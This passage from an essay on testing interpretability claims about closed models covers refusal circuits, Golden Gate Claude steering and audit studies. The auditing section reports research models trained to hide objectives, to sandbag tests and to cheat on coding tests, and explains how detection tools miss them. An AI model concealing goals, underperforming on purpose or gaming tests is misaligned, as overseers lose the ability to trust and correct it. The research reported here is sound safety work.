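In the reported circuit, the chat format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question. Features for unfamiliar names activate this group further. If the question is which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for known names and known answers suppress the group, and the model answers "Basketball".

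The results of the interventions were mostly consistent with this. When the researchers activated the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical". However, activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make it refuse the Jordan question. The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, and the researchers conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

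The circuit may also explain how the model invents answers. Claude named a famous deep-learning paper when asked for one by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who did not write it. When the request was for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, Claude said it could not name one with confidence. Some of the known-name features were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them eventually produced a refusal.

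If recognition of the name controls refusal, the outcomes should be:

| | Model knows the fact | Model does not know the fact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognises the name | Correct answer | Invented answer |
| Does not recognise the name | Refusal | Refusal |

The main rival explanation is that the model checks directly whether it knows the fact. If so, it would refuse throughout the right-hand column and answer correctly throughout the left. The two explanations predict different results for recognised names with unknown facts, and for unrecognised names with known facts. The second case is hard to construct, but a tester could look for questions that a model declines and then answers correctly when told to guess.

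### Recognition signals in open models

Evidence from open models predates Anthropic's account. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports directions in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 that distinguish known from unknown players, films, cities and songs. Raising the "unknown" direction made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing that direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

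This is good evidence that recognition can control refusal. It is much less relevant to half-known names, because Ferrando and colleagues classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the entities in between, which would probably include Karpathy.

A model can recognise a name long before it has reliable facts about the person. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured familiarity and accuracy separately in four Polish models. The activations distinguished famous names from invented ones almost perfectly at every size. Yet under a strict grader, the models gave consistently correct answers about only 0, 2, 10 and 19 of 42 famous athletes, from smallest to largest. A more lenient grader gave counts of 6, 16, 24 and 33.

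Brzezinka found only two refusals and one hedged reply in the same models' 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes. The models had the recognition signal, but apparently nothing connected it to refusal. That connection probably depends on chat training, so it could differ between companies and even between versions of Claude.

### Half-known names in closed models

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest outside test on closed models. It used the same question templates for invented artworks and research papers as for real but obscure ones. The models, which included GPT-5.2, abstained more often on the invented items and made up more about the real ones. The circuit predicts this pattern, provided the models partly recognised the real items.

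Fan and colleagues did not check that. They chose papers with fewer than 50 citations and works from local galleries, so some titles may have been completely unfamiliar to the models. They also propose a different explanation, that models guess about obscure items because a guess has some chance of being right. The result might have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for the claim about Claude, which would raise confidence in that claim from 60% to 69%.

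This result is compatible with Jung and Gonen's (2026) finding in *PhantomBench* that abstention rates for rare and non-existent concepts were strongly correlated (0.755) across models and types of question. Such a correlation can be high even if models always abstain less on rare concepts than on non-existent ones.

Jung and Gonen's other results fit less well with the idea that an unknown name leads to refusal. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave information about invented entities in 29% to 36% of replies, depending on the question. For invented technical terms, the rate was 35% when they asked what the term meant and only 2% when they asked when it originated. Familiarity alone can't explain that difference. They built the names from pieces of real ones, as in "Octave of Florian", and a model might recognise the pieces. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark that tests for invented answers, reports a similar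 weakness in Claude models, which struggled more with invented plant and bacteria species, though they often expressed uncertainty.

Fame by itself does not seem to cause errors. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models chose between scientists and made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. At low reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate was 17.4% in those cases and 34.2% in the others. Models usually have more information about famous people, so a test meant to vary only fame also varies how much information the models have.

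To vary only whether the model recognises a name, a tester could ask it about several hundred real researchers. In one set of conversations, the tester would ask for each person's field to check whether the model recognises the name. In another, the tester would offer four possible titles for each person's doctoral thesis and keep only the people for whom the model picks a wrong one. The tester would then state each remaining person's field and ask for the thesis title, with refusal allowed and web search and hidden reasoning off.

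If the circuit works as reported, the model should invent more thesis titles for names it recognises than for names it doesn't. If it assesses its knowledge directly, the rates should be similar. An incentive to guess would also predict little difference, because a guessed thesis title is almost certain to be wrong in both groups. This test, too, would have to use a successor to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

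### What a surprising prediction is worth

A surprising success has a high likelihood ratio because it would be improbable if the claim were false. The table gives illustrative probabilities for someone who has not yet seen any results:

| Prediction | Probability if the claim is true | If it is false | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude usually breaks wrapped lines in the right place | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 |
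| @@ disrupts line breaks more than letter pairs do | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 |
| Claude makes more errors about obscure people than famous ones | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 |
| Claude invents more about half-known people than unknown ones | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2 |

If confidence starts at 60%, success on the first prediction would raise it to 61%, and success on the second would raise it to 92%. Any model trained on wrapped text can be expected to learn line breaks, but there is no obvious reason for @@ to matter in a sentence about aluminum. The prediction about half-known people is less surprising, because people also bluff most readily about subjects they half know.

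Specific predictions help for the same reason. A sequence picked at random from the 180 would have a 4% chance of being among the seven most disruptive. But the rival explanation about code would also point to delimiters. If 20 of the 180 looked like code and included all seven, a random choice from those 20 would succeed 35% of the time. The ratio of 8 is therefore too high for a reader who takes that explanation seriously.

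### Predictions the developer has already tested

The ratio of 8 also applies only if nobody knows the result yet, and Gurnee and colleagues have already reported that @@ works. If an outsider repeated their exact test on the same model, it would probably succeed even if their explanation were wrong, because the behaviour is presumably real. If the probability of success were 0.95 with a correct explanation and 0.90 with a wrong one, the ratio would be only 1.06, so repeating the test would mainly check the developer's reporting.

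The developer's original success may also be weaker evidence than it looks, because readers don't know how many other predictions failed. Suppose a team tries ten independent predictions, each with the probabilities given for @@, and publishes one that succeeds. At least one success is almost certain if the claim is true and has a 65% chance if it is false, so the ratio falls from 8 to about 1.5. Gurnee and colleagues explain how the heads' behaviour in git diffs led them to @@, which makes a long unreported search less likely. They found the other six sequences by trying many, so those six don't count as predictions.

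Outsiders can do better by using the reported circuit to predict a result that the developer has not reported, and registering the prediction before their first API call. For the line-break circuit, they could predict that moving @@ towards the end of the line lets longer words overrun the limit. For the name circuit, they could predict that the model invents thesis titles more often for researchers it recognises than for those it doesn't. When registering, they should specify the model version, prompts, controls, number of samples and what result would count as a failure. They should also estimate how probable the predicted result is under each rival explanation, because people tend to find a result less surprising once they have seen it.

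## Golden Gate Claude: a steered model open to the public

In the cases so far, outsiders could change only the text that a model received, but for 24 hours in May 2024 they could also talk to a model that its developer had altered internally. Anthropic had turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, then its medium-sized commercial model. According to the announcement, if you asked this "Golden Gate Claude" how to spend $10, it would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

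Users could see for themselves how the replies had changed. They had to take Anthropic's word for what had caused the change.

### Finding the feature and holding it at a high value

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, had described the method earlier that week. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a very large set. Unlike a transcoder, it describes the activations at one point in the model and does not imitate what a layer computes. The team used it halfway through Claude, where it approximates the activations *x* as

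x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is the direction of a feature, and each *f* is how active that feature is on the current token. The training penalised feature activity as well as inaccuracy, which kept most features at zero. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, but on average fewer than 300 were active on a token. About 65% of the 34 million were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

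The autoencoder doesn't label its features, so the team named this one based on the passages that activated it most strongly, nearly all of which mention the bridge. The feature also responded to pictures of the bridge and to the first sentence of its Wikipedia article in several languages.

To steer the model, the researchers "clamped" the feature, which means that they replaced its activity with a fixed value *c*. They left the other features alone, along with the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. The new activations are therefore

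x′ = x + (c − f(x))d

They made this change at every token, in both the user's message and the reply, and let the later layers run normally. In their published example, *c* was ten times the highest activity they had seen in the autoencoder's training data. Typically, values within the normal range had no interesting effect, and extreme values, such as a hundred times the maximum, made the model produce nonsense. Anthropic's announcement did not give the strength used in the public version.

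### What users saw and what they took on trust

In *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison asked the model for names for a pet pelican. The first suggestion was "Golden Gate", to suit the bird's orange colour and "beautiful suspension cables". The model's recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels included an instruction to pour the chocolate over "the bridge/brick combination" and a note that pedestrians could still walk along it.

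*golden gate claude, round 1* (riceissa, 2024) records a longer conversation. The user proposed a game in which the model could not mention San Francisco or the bridge for ten replies. The model lost by referring to "the iconic San Francisco bridge" while agreeing to play. It lost again when the user proposed a second round. On the third try, the user asked the model where it was located, and it described the Golden Gate Bridge rising between the cliffs.

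The effect varied. Anthropic reports that the model answered a question about its physical form with "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". In riceissa's conversation, the public version said it was an AI with no physical form. Anthropic may have steered the public version less strongly, but the difference could also be chance, since the examples collected in UCSF Neuro AI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024) include the model claiming to be the bridge. People probably shared the funniest replies, so these examples are a poor guide to how often the bridge came up.

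If Anthropic's description is accurate, the demonstration is good evidence that raising this one feature has a specific and wide-reaching effect. A random disturbance of the same size probably wouldn't make a model talk fluently about one landmark. But users could not check three parts of that description.

Anthropic said it produced the effect without a system prompt (hidden instructions added to every conversation) or fine-tuning. There is no particular reason to doubt this, but a model instructed to bring up the bridge could have given many of the same replies.

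Users also couldn't tell whether Anthropic had changed only one feature. The company had found features for Alcatraz, the 1906 earthquake and the film *Vertigo* with directions similar to the bridge feature's, so a large push along one is also a smaller push along the others. Raising several features at once might have produced much the same conversations.

The third part is that the feature stands for the bridge in normal use. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that Anthropic's own automated ratings class the median text where the feature is active as irrelevant to the bridge. One reply, similar to a point Templeton and colleagues make, is that weak activity affects the model's output less than strong activity. Even so, if the public version used a strength like the published one, the feature was active far above any level seen in ordinary text, so that version provides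 very weak evidence about what the feature does at the low levels where it is usually active.

The demonstration also provides little evidence about features in general. Anthropic chose this feature from millions, so the demonstration has the same weakness as a successful prediction picked from many attempts.

### Side effects and a narrow usable range

Five months later, Anthropic tested steering more systematically. *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) covers 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet, mostly related to social bias and politics, at strengths from −20 to 20. The model's scores on two knowledge tests changed relatively little between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range, which was about the same for all 29 features. If these strengths use the same units as the earlier paper, the published bridge example, at a strength of 10, was well outside that range.

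The features' labels predicted only some of their effects. Moving a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender-bias score by 10%, but it raised the age-bias score more, by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, as expected. It also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9%.

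Anthropic concludes that the texts that activate a feature may not match what the feature does when someone amplifies it. This makes the Golden Gate Bridge feature a less typical example than it seemed in May. It also complicates the claims about rhymes and state capitals, because an intervention can change an answer through side effects as well as through the concept named in the label. This is less of a problem for the swap from Texas to California, because the model gave the specific answer the researchers had predicted.

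A similar experiment on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, used a feature for the Eiffel Tower and found that steering was useful only within a narrow range of strengths. The best strength was roughly twice the feature's highest recorded activity, and it varied with the question. At a strength of 8, the model described itself as a large metal structure when asked who it was, but steering had no obvious effect on its business ideas. At 11, the tower appeared in the business ideas, but the model answered the question about its identity with gibberish.

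Claude apparently stayed coherent at ten times its feature's maximum activation, perhaps because Claude is larger or because its feature was better. The two models' activation scales may also not be comparable, since each depends on its own autoencoder. The difference is therefore hardly evidence against Anthropic's account.

### Telling steering from an instruction

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under practical assumptions, steering almost surely produces activations that no prompt could produce. There are only countably many prompts, so they can produce only countably many points in the continuous space of activations. Adding a vector to one of those points has zero probability of landing exactly on another. The proof covers adding a fixed vector at every token, which is nearly what clamping does when the feature would otherwise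 be inactive.

The researchers also tested three small open models with an algorithm that works out a prompt from the activations it produces. The algorithm recovered every prompt from normal activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token.

An API user sees only text, however, and different activations can produce the same text. The proof rules out an exact match in the activations but allows a close one. In one of the experiments, long prompts full of examples eventually made a model behave much as it did under steering, even though its activations had moved further from the steered ones.

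*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) finds that popular steering methods do not reproduce how prompts work inside a model, and that steering improves when its strength varies from token to token. Clamping holds the feature at the same level throughout, so a clamped model might mention the bridge even where it doesn't fit. A model instructed to mention the bridge would be more likely to add a sentence about it at the start or end of its reply.

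How steering compares with prompting also depends on the target. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering scored 90.8 on personality traits, against 87.9 for prompting Llama 3.1 8B. On imitations of public figures, steering scored 51.4, against 89.1 for prompting. These are average differences between known methods, and identifying which method someone has used on an unknown model is harder.

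The table gives invented probabilities for four observations. The last column assumes that the developer wrote the instruction to make the model look steered, for example by telling it to try to avoid the subject and fail.

| Observation | Steered model | Plain instruction | Instruction to imitate steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The bridge appears in unrelated answers | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
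| The model agrees to avoid the bridge, then mentions it | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| The bridge spoils working code or a sum | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Replies break down as the strength rises | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The most striking thing about the demonstration was that the model brought up the bridge in unrelated answers, but this behavior is equally likely whether a model is steered or simply instructed to do it (a likelihood ratio of 1). In the Llama experiment, a plain instruction to mention the Eiffel Tower in every reply worked better than steering and produced more fluent replies.

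Losing riceissa's game is better evidence of steering. A loss is 3.5 times as likely from a steered model as from one given a plain instruction, but only about 1.2 times as likely as from one given an instruction written to imitate steering. Fine-tuning would be another strong rival explanation, because a model trained on thousands of replies about the bridge would probably lose too.

Unprompted self-correction might also help distinguish a steered model from an instructed one. A steered model might mention the bridge and then withdraw the remark as irrelevant, while an instructed model would have less reason to do so. In riceissa's conversation, the model admitted its mistakes only after the user pointed them out. Earlier, when the user asked why it kept mentioning the bridge, it replied, "You're absolutely right, I don't actually keep mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge". Its later admissions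 may therefore show a habit of agreeing more than any ability to monitor its own replies.

Side effects are a poor way to tell steering from instructions, because instructions have them too. In Durmus and colleagues (2024), *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”*, prompts that gave Claude a view on abortion also changed its answers on immigration. The share of anti-immigration answers ranged from 16.3% to 51.45%, depending on which view on abortion the prompt gave.

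Testing several steering strengths would be more informative. In the appendix, the team raised the gender-bias feature and asked Claude to complete a sentence about a nurse. With no steering, Claude offered several completions, some with "he" and some with "she". At a strength of 5, it gave one completion and then discussed the number of women in nursing. At 12, it ignored the sentence and rambled about schoolteachers. A model following an instruction should stay fluent however forcefully the instruction is worded. Stronger wording does not always produce a stronger effect either. Claude gave anti-abortion answers 83% of the time when told to hold generally anti-abortion views and 68% of the time when told to hold strong ones.

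Golden Gate Claude's users could not change the steering strength, but they could have compared its replies statistically with those of ordinary Claude 3 Sonnet, which was available at the time. A tester could have given the ordinary model various instructions about the bridge, sent both versions the same questions, and recorded whether each reply mentioned the bridge, where the first mention came and whether the answer was still correct. If one version answered 60% of the questions correctly and the other 75%, about 150 questions to each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

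Such a difference would show that the public version was not simply Claude with that instruction. A different instruction might still explain the replies, but the steering account would become more credible if many people tried to write a matching prompt and failed. If someone found one, the replies would no longer be evidence of steering, though Anthropic's account could still be true.

### What a testable release would include

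Neuronpedia, a public website, already lets users steer open models. Users can choose a feature, set its strength and compare the steered output with the model's normal output. A developer could offer the same controls for a closed model without releasing its weights.

Users should be able to adjust the feature's strength from zero to the point where the replies break down. They could then check whether the bridge appears gradually in the replies, and whether the useful range of strengths varies with the question, as it did in Llama.

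Testing the effect of steering requires an unsteered baseline with the same system prompt and sampling settings, so that steering is the only difference. Users in 2024 could compare Golden Gate Claude with ordinary Claude 3 Sonnet but could not confirm that everything else was the same.

As a control, users should be able to raise random features by the same amount, measured by the length of the vector added to the activations. Raising each feature to ten times its maximum activation may push the model much harder for one feature than for another. If random features also made the model talk about fog and landmarks, that effect would be less specific to the bridge feature than it seemed.

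Randomly chosen features could also be used to test the labels. The developer would first publish the labels, and outsiders would then draw 20 features. Raters would read replies from the model steered with each feature and try to match them to the 20 labels. Guessing would produce one correct match on average, and eight or more only about once in 100,000 attempts. A high score would show that the labels predict the effects of features the developer had not picked, which a single demonstration cannot show.

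A dishonest developer could still fake this test by turning each label into a hidden instruction. Including features that have no label would make faking harder, because the developer would have no description to base an instruction on. If outsiders could also raise two features at once, at strengths of their choice, the developer would need a convincing instruction for every combination.

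## Trials on models whose internals are known

Researchers can use models whose internals they know to measure how reliable outside inferences are. In some trials, they train a hidden behaviour into a model and ask other people to find it. In other trials, they identify a mechanism in an open model and check whether they can use it to predict how the model handles unfamiliar input.

### Searching for a planted behaviour

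In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and conceal it, then had four teams investigate the model. Three teams found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Four attempts on one model are too few to give a reliable success rate, and human teams cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

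Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the investigator and built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for it to examine. They gave each version one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Half of the versions learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from synthetic documents that described it. Further training taught each version not to admit to its behaviour. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses matched the behaviour.

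| Tools | Successful runs |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and continuing raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat and writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefill | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, a helper model wrote many varied prompts for the agent. Without the helper, the same tools did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent seldom used them well. In two thirds of the runs where raw-text continuation was available, the agent never tried it.

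Tools that read or alter activations helped on some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models that had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession, but lowered it by 3.5 percentage points on those that had received the stronger kind.

Prompting had an advantage because the planted behaviours appear in text. For example, a model that always flatters people will flatter the investigator too. Models trained on documents about their own behaviour were especially easy to expose by having them continue raw text, perhaps because this resembles their training. The best tool found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on those models.

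Internal tools produced clues that the agent still had to interpret. In a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent went on asking generic coding questions. Steering towards honesty made models claim faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. According to *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), internal tools can also fail because a model can refuse a direct question about a secret without activating the secret internally, which leaves nothing for the tools to detect.

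These results are less encouraging for API customers than the table suggests. Anthropic has withdrawn prefill from its newer models, and a chat API does not normally let customers continue raw text or write the user's turn. Their access is closer to that of the agent with ordinary chat, which succeeded in about a third of runs. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and more strongly trained against confessing, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

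AuditBench also contains no harmless models, so it cannot measure false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included some. One team trained models to hide their abilities in tests, along with harmless models that had odd habits, and another team tried to tell them apart but could not do so reliably. Prompting failed against models that convincingly imitated a weaker one, and the odd habits caused false alarms. Probes on the activations were more promising, but the habits caused errors there too. Training the models on correct answers worked best, although it sometimes improved the harmless models as well.

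### From a tendency to the rule behind it

In AuditBench, an agent could report that a model flatters people without saying which features or circuits produce that tendency. The equivalent result for Claude's couplets would be that the second line builds toward the rhyme, without the further finding that a "rabbit" feature is active at the newline.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, set a task closer to finding a mechanism. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each model's rule used one to four of ten listed facts. Some models also learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to describe a false rule based on other facts, and some learned no explanation. An AI investigator saw ten decisions by each model and proposed a rule, which a second AI model used to predict the remaining decisions.

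When the explanations were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were false or missing, the best internal methods, which measure how strongly each fact in the input affects the decision, raised accuracy by three to five percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

The researchers prove a limit on how much internal information can help:

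gain ≤ √(I/2)

The gain is the increase in the best achievable accuracy. *I* is the information, in nats, that the internal reading adds about the next decision beyond what the new input, the earlier decisions and the explanation provide. If a truthful explanation determines the next decision, *I* is zero and the internal reading cannot improve accuracy. Ten decisions alone often leave room for improvement, because a rule that uses four facts has 16 branches, more than ten examples can cover.

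Most of the internal tools mainly detected which facts were in the input and their values, not which facts determined the decision. Similarly, probes could read the rhyme at the newline in Qwen3-32B, but patching the newline almost never changed the rhyme. The result is a reason for some caution about circuits in general, but it is weaker evidence against Anthropic's circuits because the team used existing transcoders for a small model and did not follow up each graph with interventions.

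Even a correct answer in *Pando* identifies only the rule. Zhong and colleagues generated the training data from a decision tree, but they do not claim that their models store the rule as that tree.

### Does a known mechanism predict new behaviour?

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) works in the opposite direction, starting from a mechanism. It covers five tasks, mainly in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one, the model reads an unfinished sentence such as "Ann and Ben went out, and Ben gave the keys to" and should continue with "Ann". Earlier research found that models do this with an internal variable that records whether the answer is the first or the second name.

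The team changed details that should not matter, such as the wording or the language of the names, and tried to predict which answers would still be correct. Their main method is to take the variable from the new prompt and insert it into prompts the model already handles correctly. If the output changes as the mechanism implies, they predict that the model will answer the new prompt correctly.

The table compares this method with predictions from the model's output probabilities, using the best-scoring version of each. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.

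| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Score using the mechanism | Score using output probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price ranges, lira sign for dollar sign | 96% to 91% | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Choosing a name, names in another language | 98% to 83% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| General-knowledge exam, distracting text added | 65% to 55% | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Following an instruction, prompt reworded | 97% to 92% | 0.77 | 0.74 |

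The mechanism helped most on the first two tasks, where researchers understand it well. The advantage was small on the other two, where they know only part of it. The method did best on eight of the ten changes tested.

This is good evidence that mechanisms can be used to predict behaviour, but the method requires reading the activations on every new prompt to check whether the mechanism is working. An API user can't read them and has to assume that it is. When Huang and colleagues reworded the name sentences, accuracy fell from 98% to 71%. An outsider who knew the correct mechanism and expected correct answers would have been wrong on 29% of the reworded prompts. They deliberately chose changes that caused errors, so the typical failure rate is probably lower.

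### Right predictions from the wrong component

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) uses new kinds of input to decide between rival interpretations, as do the tests proposed for Claude. But a partly wrong interpretation can also lead to a correct prediction.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 very small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were valid. In the training data, valid strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and were properly nested. Invalid strings failed both conditions, so a model could get a perfect score by counting brackets or by checking the nesting. The researchers then tested the models on strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers of each bracket but are not properly nested.

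In some models, attention heads distinguished positions where too many brackets had already closed. Models whose heads made this distinction on ordinary strings usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings. The obvious interpretation is that these heads carry out the rule.

To test this, the team made every head spread its attention evenly. As expected, models whose heads had attended to the misplaced brackets then followed the nesting rule less well. But models with a more common type of head, whose attention also depends on how the string ends, followed it better. The presence of these heads had predicted that a model would follow the rule, even though their attention patterns made it do so less well. In a second experiment, on 79 models that turned statements into questions, the presence of a similar kind of head also predicted that a model would follow the rule, but disabling the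 head left the behaviour essentially unchanged.

Mechanisms also changed with the input. A quarter of the more common heads switched to attending to misplaced brackets on the new strings. Some one-layer models judged ordinary strings almost perfectly but judged the new ones only by whether the first bracket was open. Studying them on ordinary strings would not have revealed this. Spreading the attention evenly reduced accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, and these effects correlated only weakly (0.24) with the effects on the new strings.

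These transformers have at most three layers, so the proportions may not apply to Claude. The results still show that a behavioural test can confirm a prediction even when the claim about which component is responsible is wrong.

### Is outside access enough for an audit?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need access to more than a system's inputs and outputs. Auditors cannot test every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter and may miss rare failures. They also cannot study the parts of a system separately, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the answers without fixing the underlying fault. Casper and colleagues also warn that explanations based only on outputs are often unreliable. With access to weights and activations, auditors can run stronger attacks, study mechanisms directly,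 and fine-tune the model, which can reveal dormant abilities.

In mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a practising auditor replied that an audit should establish whether a system is causing harm, and that finding the cause is an engineer's job. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more moderate. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and credits black-box tests with showing how the system really behaves.

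AuditBench now provides the best evidence in favor of auditing from the outside. Its most successful tools used only text, so access to activations does not automatically help an investigator find more. But in the sandbagging game, prompting failed and further training was the most useful method, which supports Casper and colleagues.

The reply is much weaker when the question is about mechanism. mathbabe accepts that black-box explanations are often unreliable and says auditors should stop looking for explanations. That advice doesn't help a reader who wants to know whether Claude stores a rhyme at the newline, though it may be sensible for someone checking whether a hospital's software treats patients fairly.

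### Realistic likelihood ratios

Failing to find a behaviour should only modestly lower confidence that the model has it. With ordinary chat, the AuditBench agent missed the planted behaviour in 64.5% of runs. If the agent would almost never name a behaviour that the model lacks, a failed search has a likelihood ratio of about 0.65, which would lower confidence of 60% to 49%. The likelihood ratio for a successful search can't be calculated without knowing how often the agent names behaviours that the model lacks.

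For mechanism claims, suppose a reported circuit predicts a surprising result on a new kind of input. The result has a probability of 0.9 if the mechanism operates on that input and 0.1 if it does not. A tester who assumes that a real mechanism always carries over to new input would use a likelihood ratio of 9 if the result appears and 0.11 if it does not.

Suppose a real mechanism has only a 70% chance of carrying over to the new input, roughly the model's accuracy on the reworded name sentences. If the claim is true, the probability of success is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. A failure becomes much weaker evidence against the claim, because the mechanism may be real but inactive on that input.

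A claim that a particular component is responsible may be false even though the model follows the predicted procedure, because the model may use other parts, as some of the bracket models did. If the claim is false and there is a 50% chance that the model follows the procedure anyway, the probability of success is 0.5 × 0.66 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.38.

| Claim and assumption | Ratio for success | Ratio for failure | Confidence after success, from 60% | After failure |
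| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Procedure, always carries over | 9 | 0.11 | 93% | 14% |
| Procedure, carries over 70% of the time | 6.6 | 0.38 | 91% | 36% |
| Named component, same 70% | 1.7 | 0.55 | 72% | 45% |

By this reasoning, the earlier ratio of 8 for the @@ prediction may be reasonable for the claim that @@ makes Claude restart its character count, but it is too high for the claim that particular attention heads cause the restart.

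The 70% and 50% are rough guesses. To measure the first, testers could find the same mechanism in several open models, change the input as they plan to for the closed one, and record how often the mechanism still operates. To measure the second, they would need to disable the named component in each of those models and check whether the predicted behaviour survives.

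## What input-output behaviour can and cannot fix

In the experiments on small transformers, some models kept following the predicted rule after researchers disabled the heads that seemed responsible for it. Asking the models more questions would not have exposed the mistake, because their answers matched the predictions. More generally, the mathematician Edward F. Moore proved in 1956 that no finite series of inputs and outputs is enough to identify a completely unknown machine.

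Moore's machines move between a finite number of internal states. Suppose one has a button and a lamp, and the lamp is on whenever the number of presses so far is even. The machine may have two states, for even and odd, or four states that track the remainder when the number of presses is divided by four, with the lamp on when the remainder is 0 or 2. These two machines have different internal states but behave identically, however often someone presses the button.

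A third machine might copy them for a million presses and then leave the lamp off for good. A longer test would reveal the difference, but a tester who knows nothing about the machine can't tell how long to test. Moore showed that if the tester knows the maximum number of states in advance, and the machine can get from any state to any other, a long enough experiment identifies the machine, except for redundant states such as the extra two in the four-state counter.

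Someone testing Claude from its text alone will miss some differences in mechanism because they appear only on prompts nobody has tried, and others because they never appear in the text.

### Two theories of a mental image

In the 1970s psychologists disagreed about what happens when a person pictures an object. Some held that the mind stores something like a picture, and others that it stores propositions, or abstract statements about the object. Anderson (1978) argued that behaviour could not be used to decide between the two views.

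His argument splits a theory into a representation and the processes that work on it. An encoding process turns what a person sees into a representation, a process T changes that representation, and a decoding process D turns the result into a response. Now take a rival theory with a different representation, and let f translate each state of the first theory into a state of the second. The rival can reproduce every response if its processes are

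T* = f T f⁻¹ and D* = D f⁻¹

The rival theory converts its state into the first theory's terms, applies the first theory's rules, and converts the result back into its own terms. In practice there is usually a simpler way to get the same effect.

In an experiment Anderson uses as an example, people saw a tilted letter and had to decide whether it was normal or mirror-reversed. In an imagery theory, the mind might store the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares and rotate the grid in small steps until the letter is upright. In a propositional theory, it might store a list of the letter's lines, with their lengths and their angles to the letter's axis, and change the angle of the axis in equally small steps. Both theories predict that people take longer to judge a more tilted letter. The proof covers reaction times in general, if each step in the rival theory can take the same time as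 the corresponding step in the original.

The proof requires the translation f to preserve every distinction that the original theory makes between stimuli. A theory in which the mind stores letters without their left-right orientation could never mimic one in which it distinguishes R from its mirror image. Behavioural tests can therefore rule out representations that lack necessary information, even if they can't determine the form in which the mind stores that information.

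Anderson still saw a use for testing, since many models make different predictions and a result that refutes one model also refutes all its equivalents. He thought parsimony might establish whether people use one code or two for words and pictures, but not whether either code is pictorial. Only decisive physiological evidence could settle the second question, and he doubted that neuroscientists would find it.

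### Conversation by lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) used a thought experiment to argue that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour. Programmers list every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour, an enormous but finite number, and keep those that read as conversations in which one party responds sensibly.

When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types that string's second sentence. After the person's next remark, it looks for strings that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on. The machine could hold a sensible conversation for an hour on any subject, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of every reply in advance.

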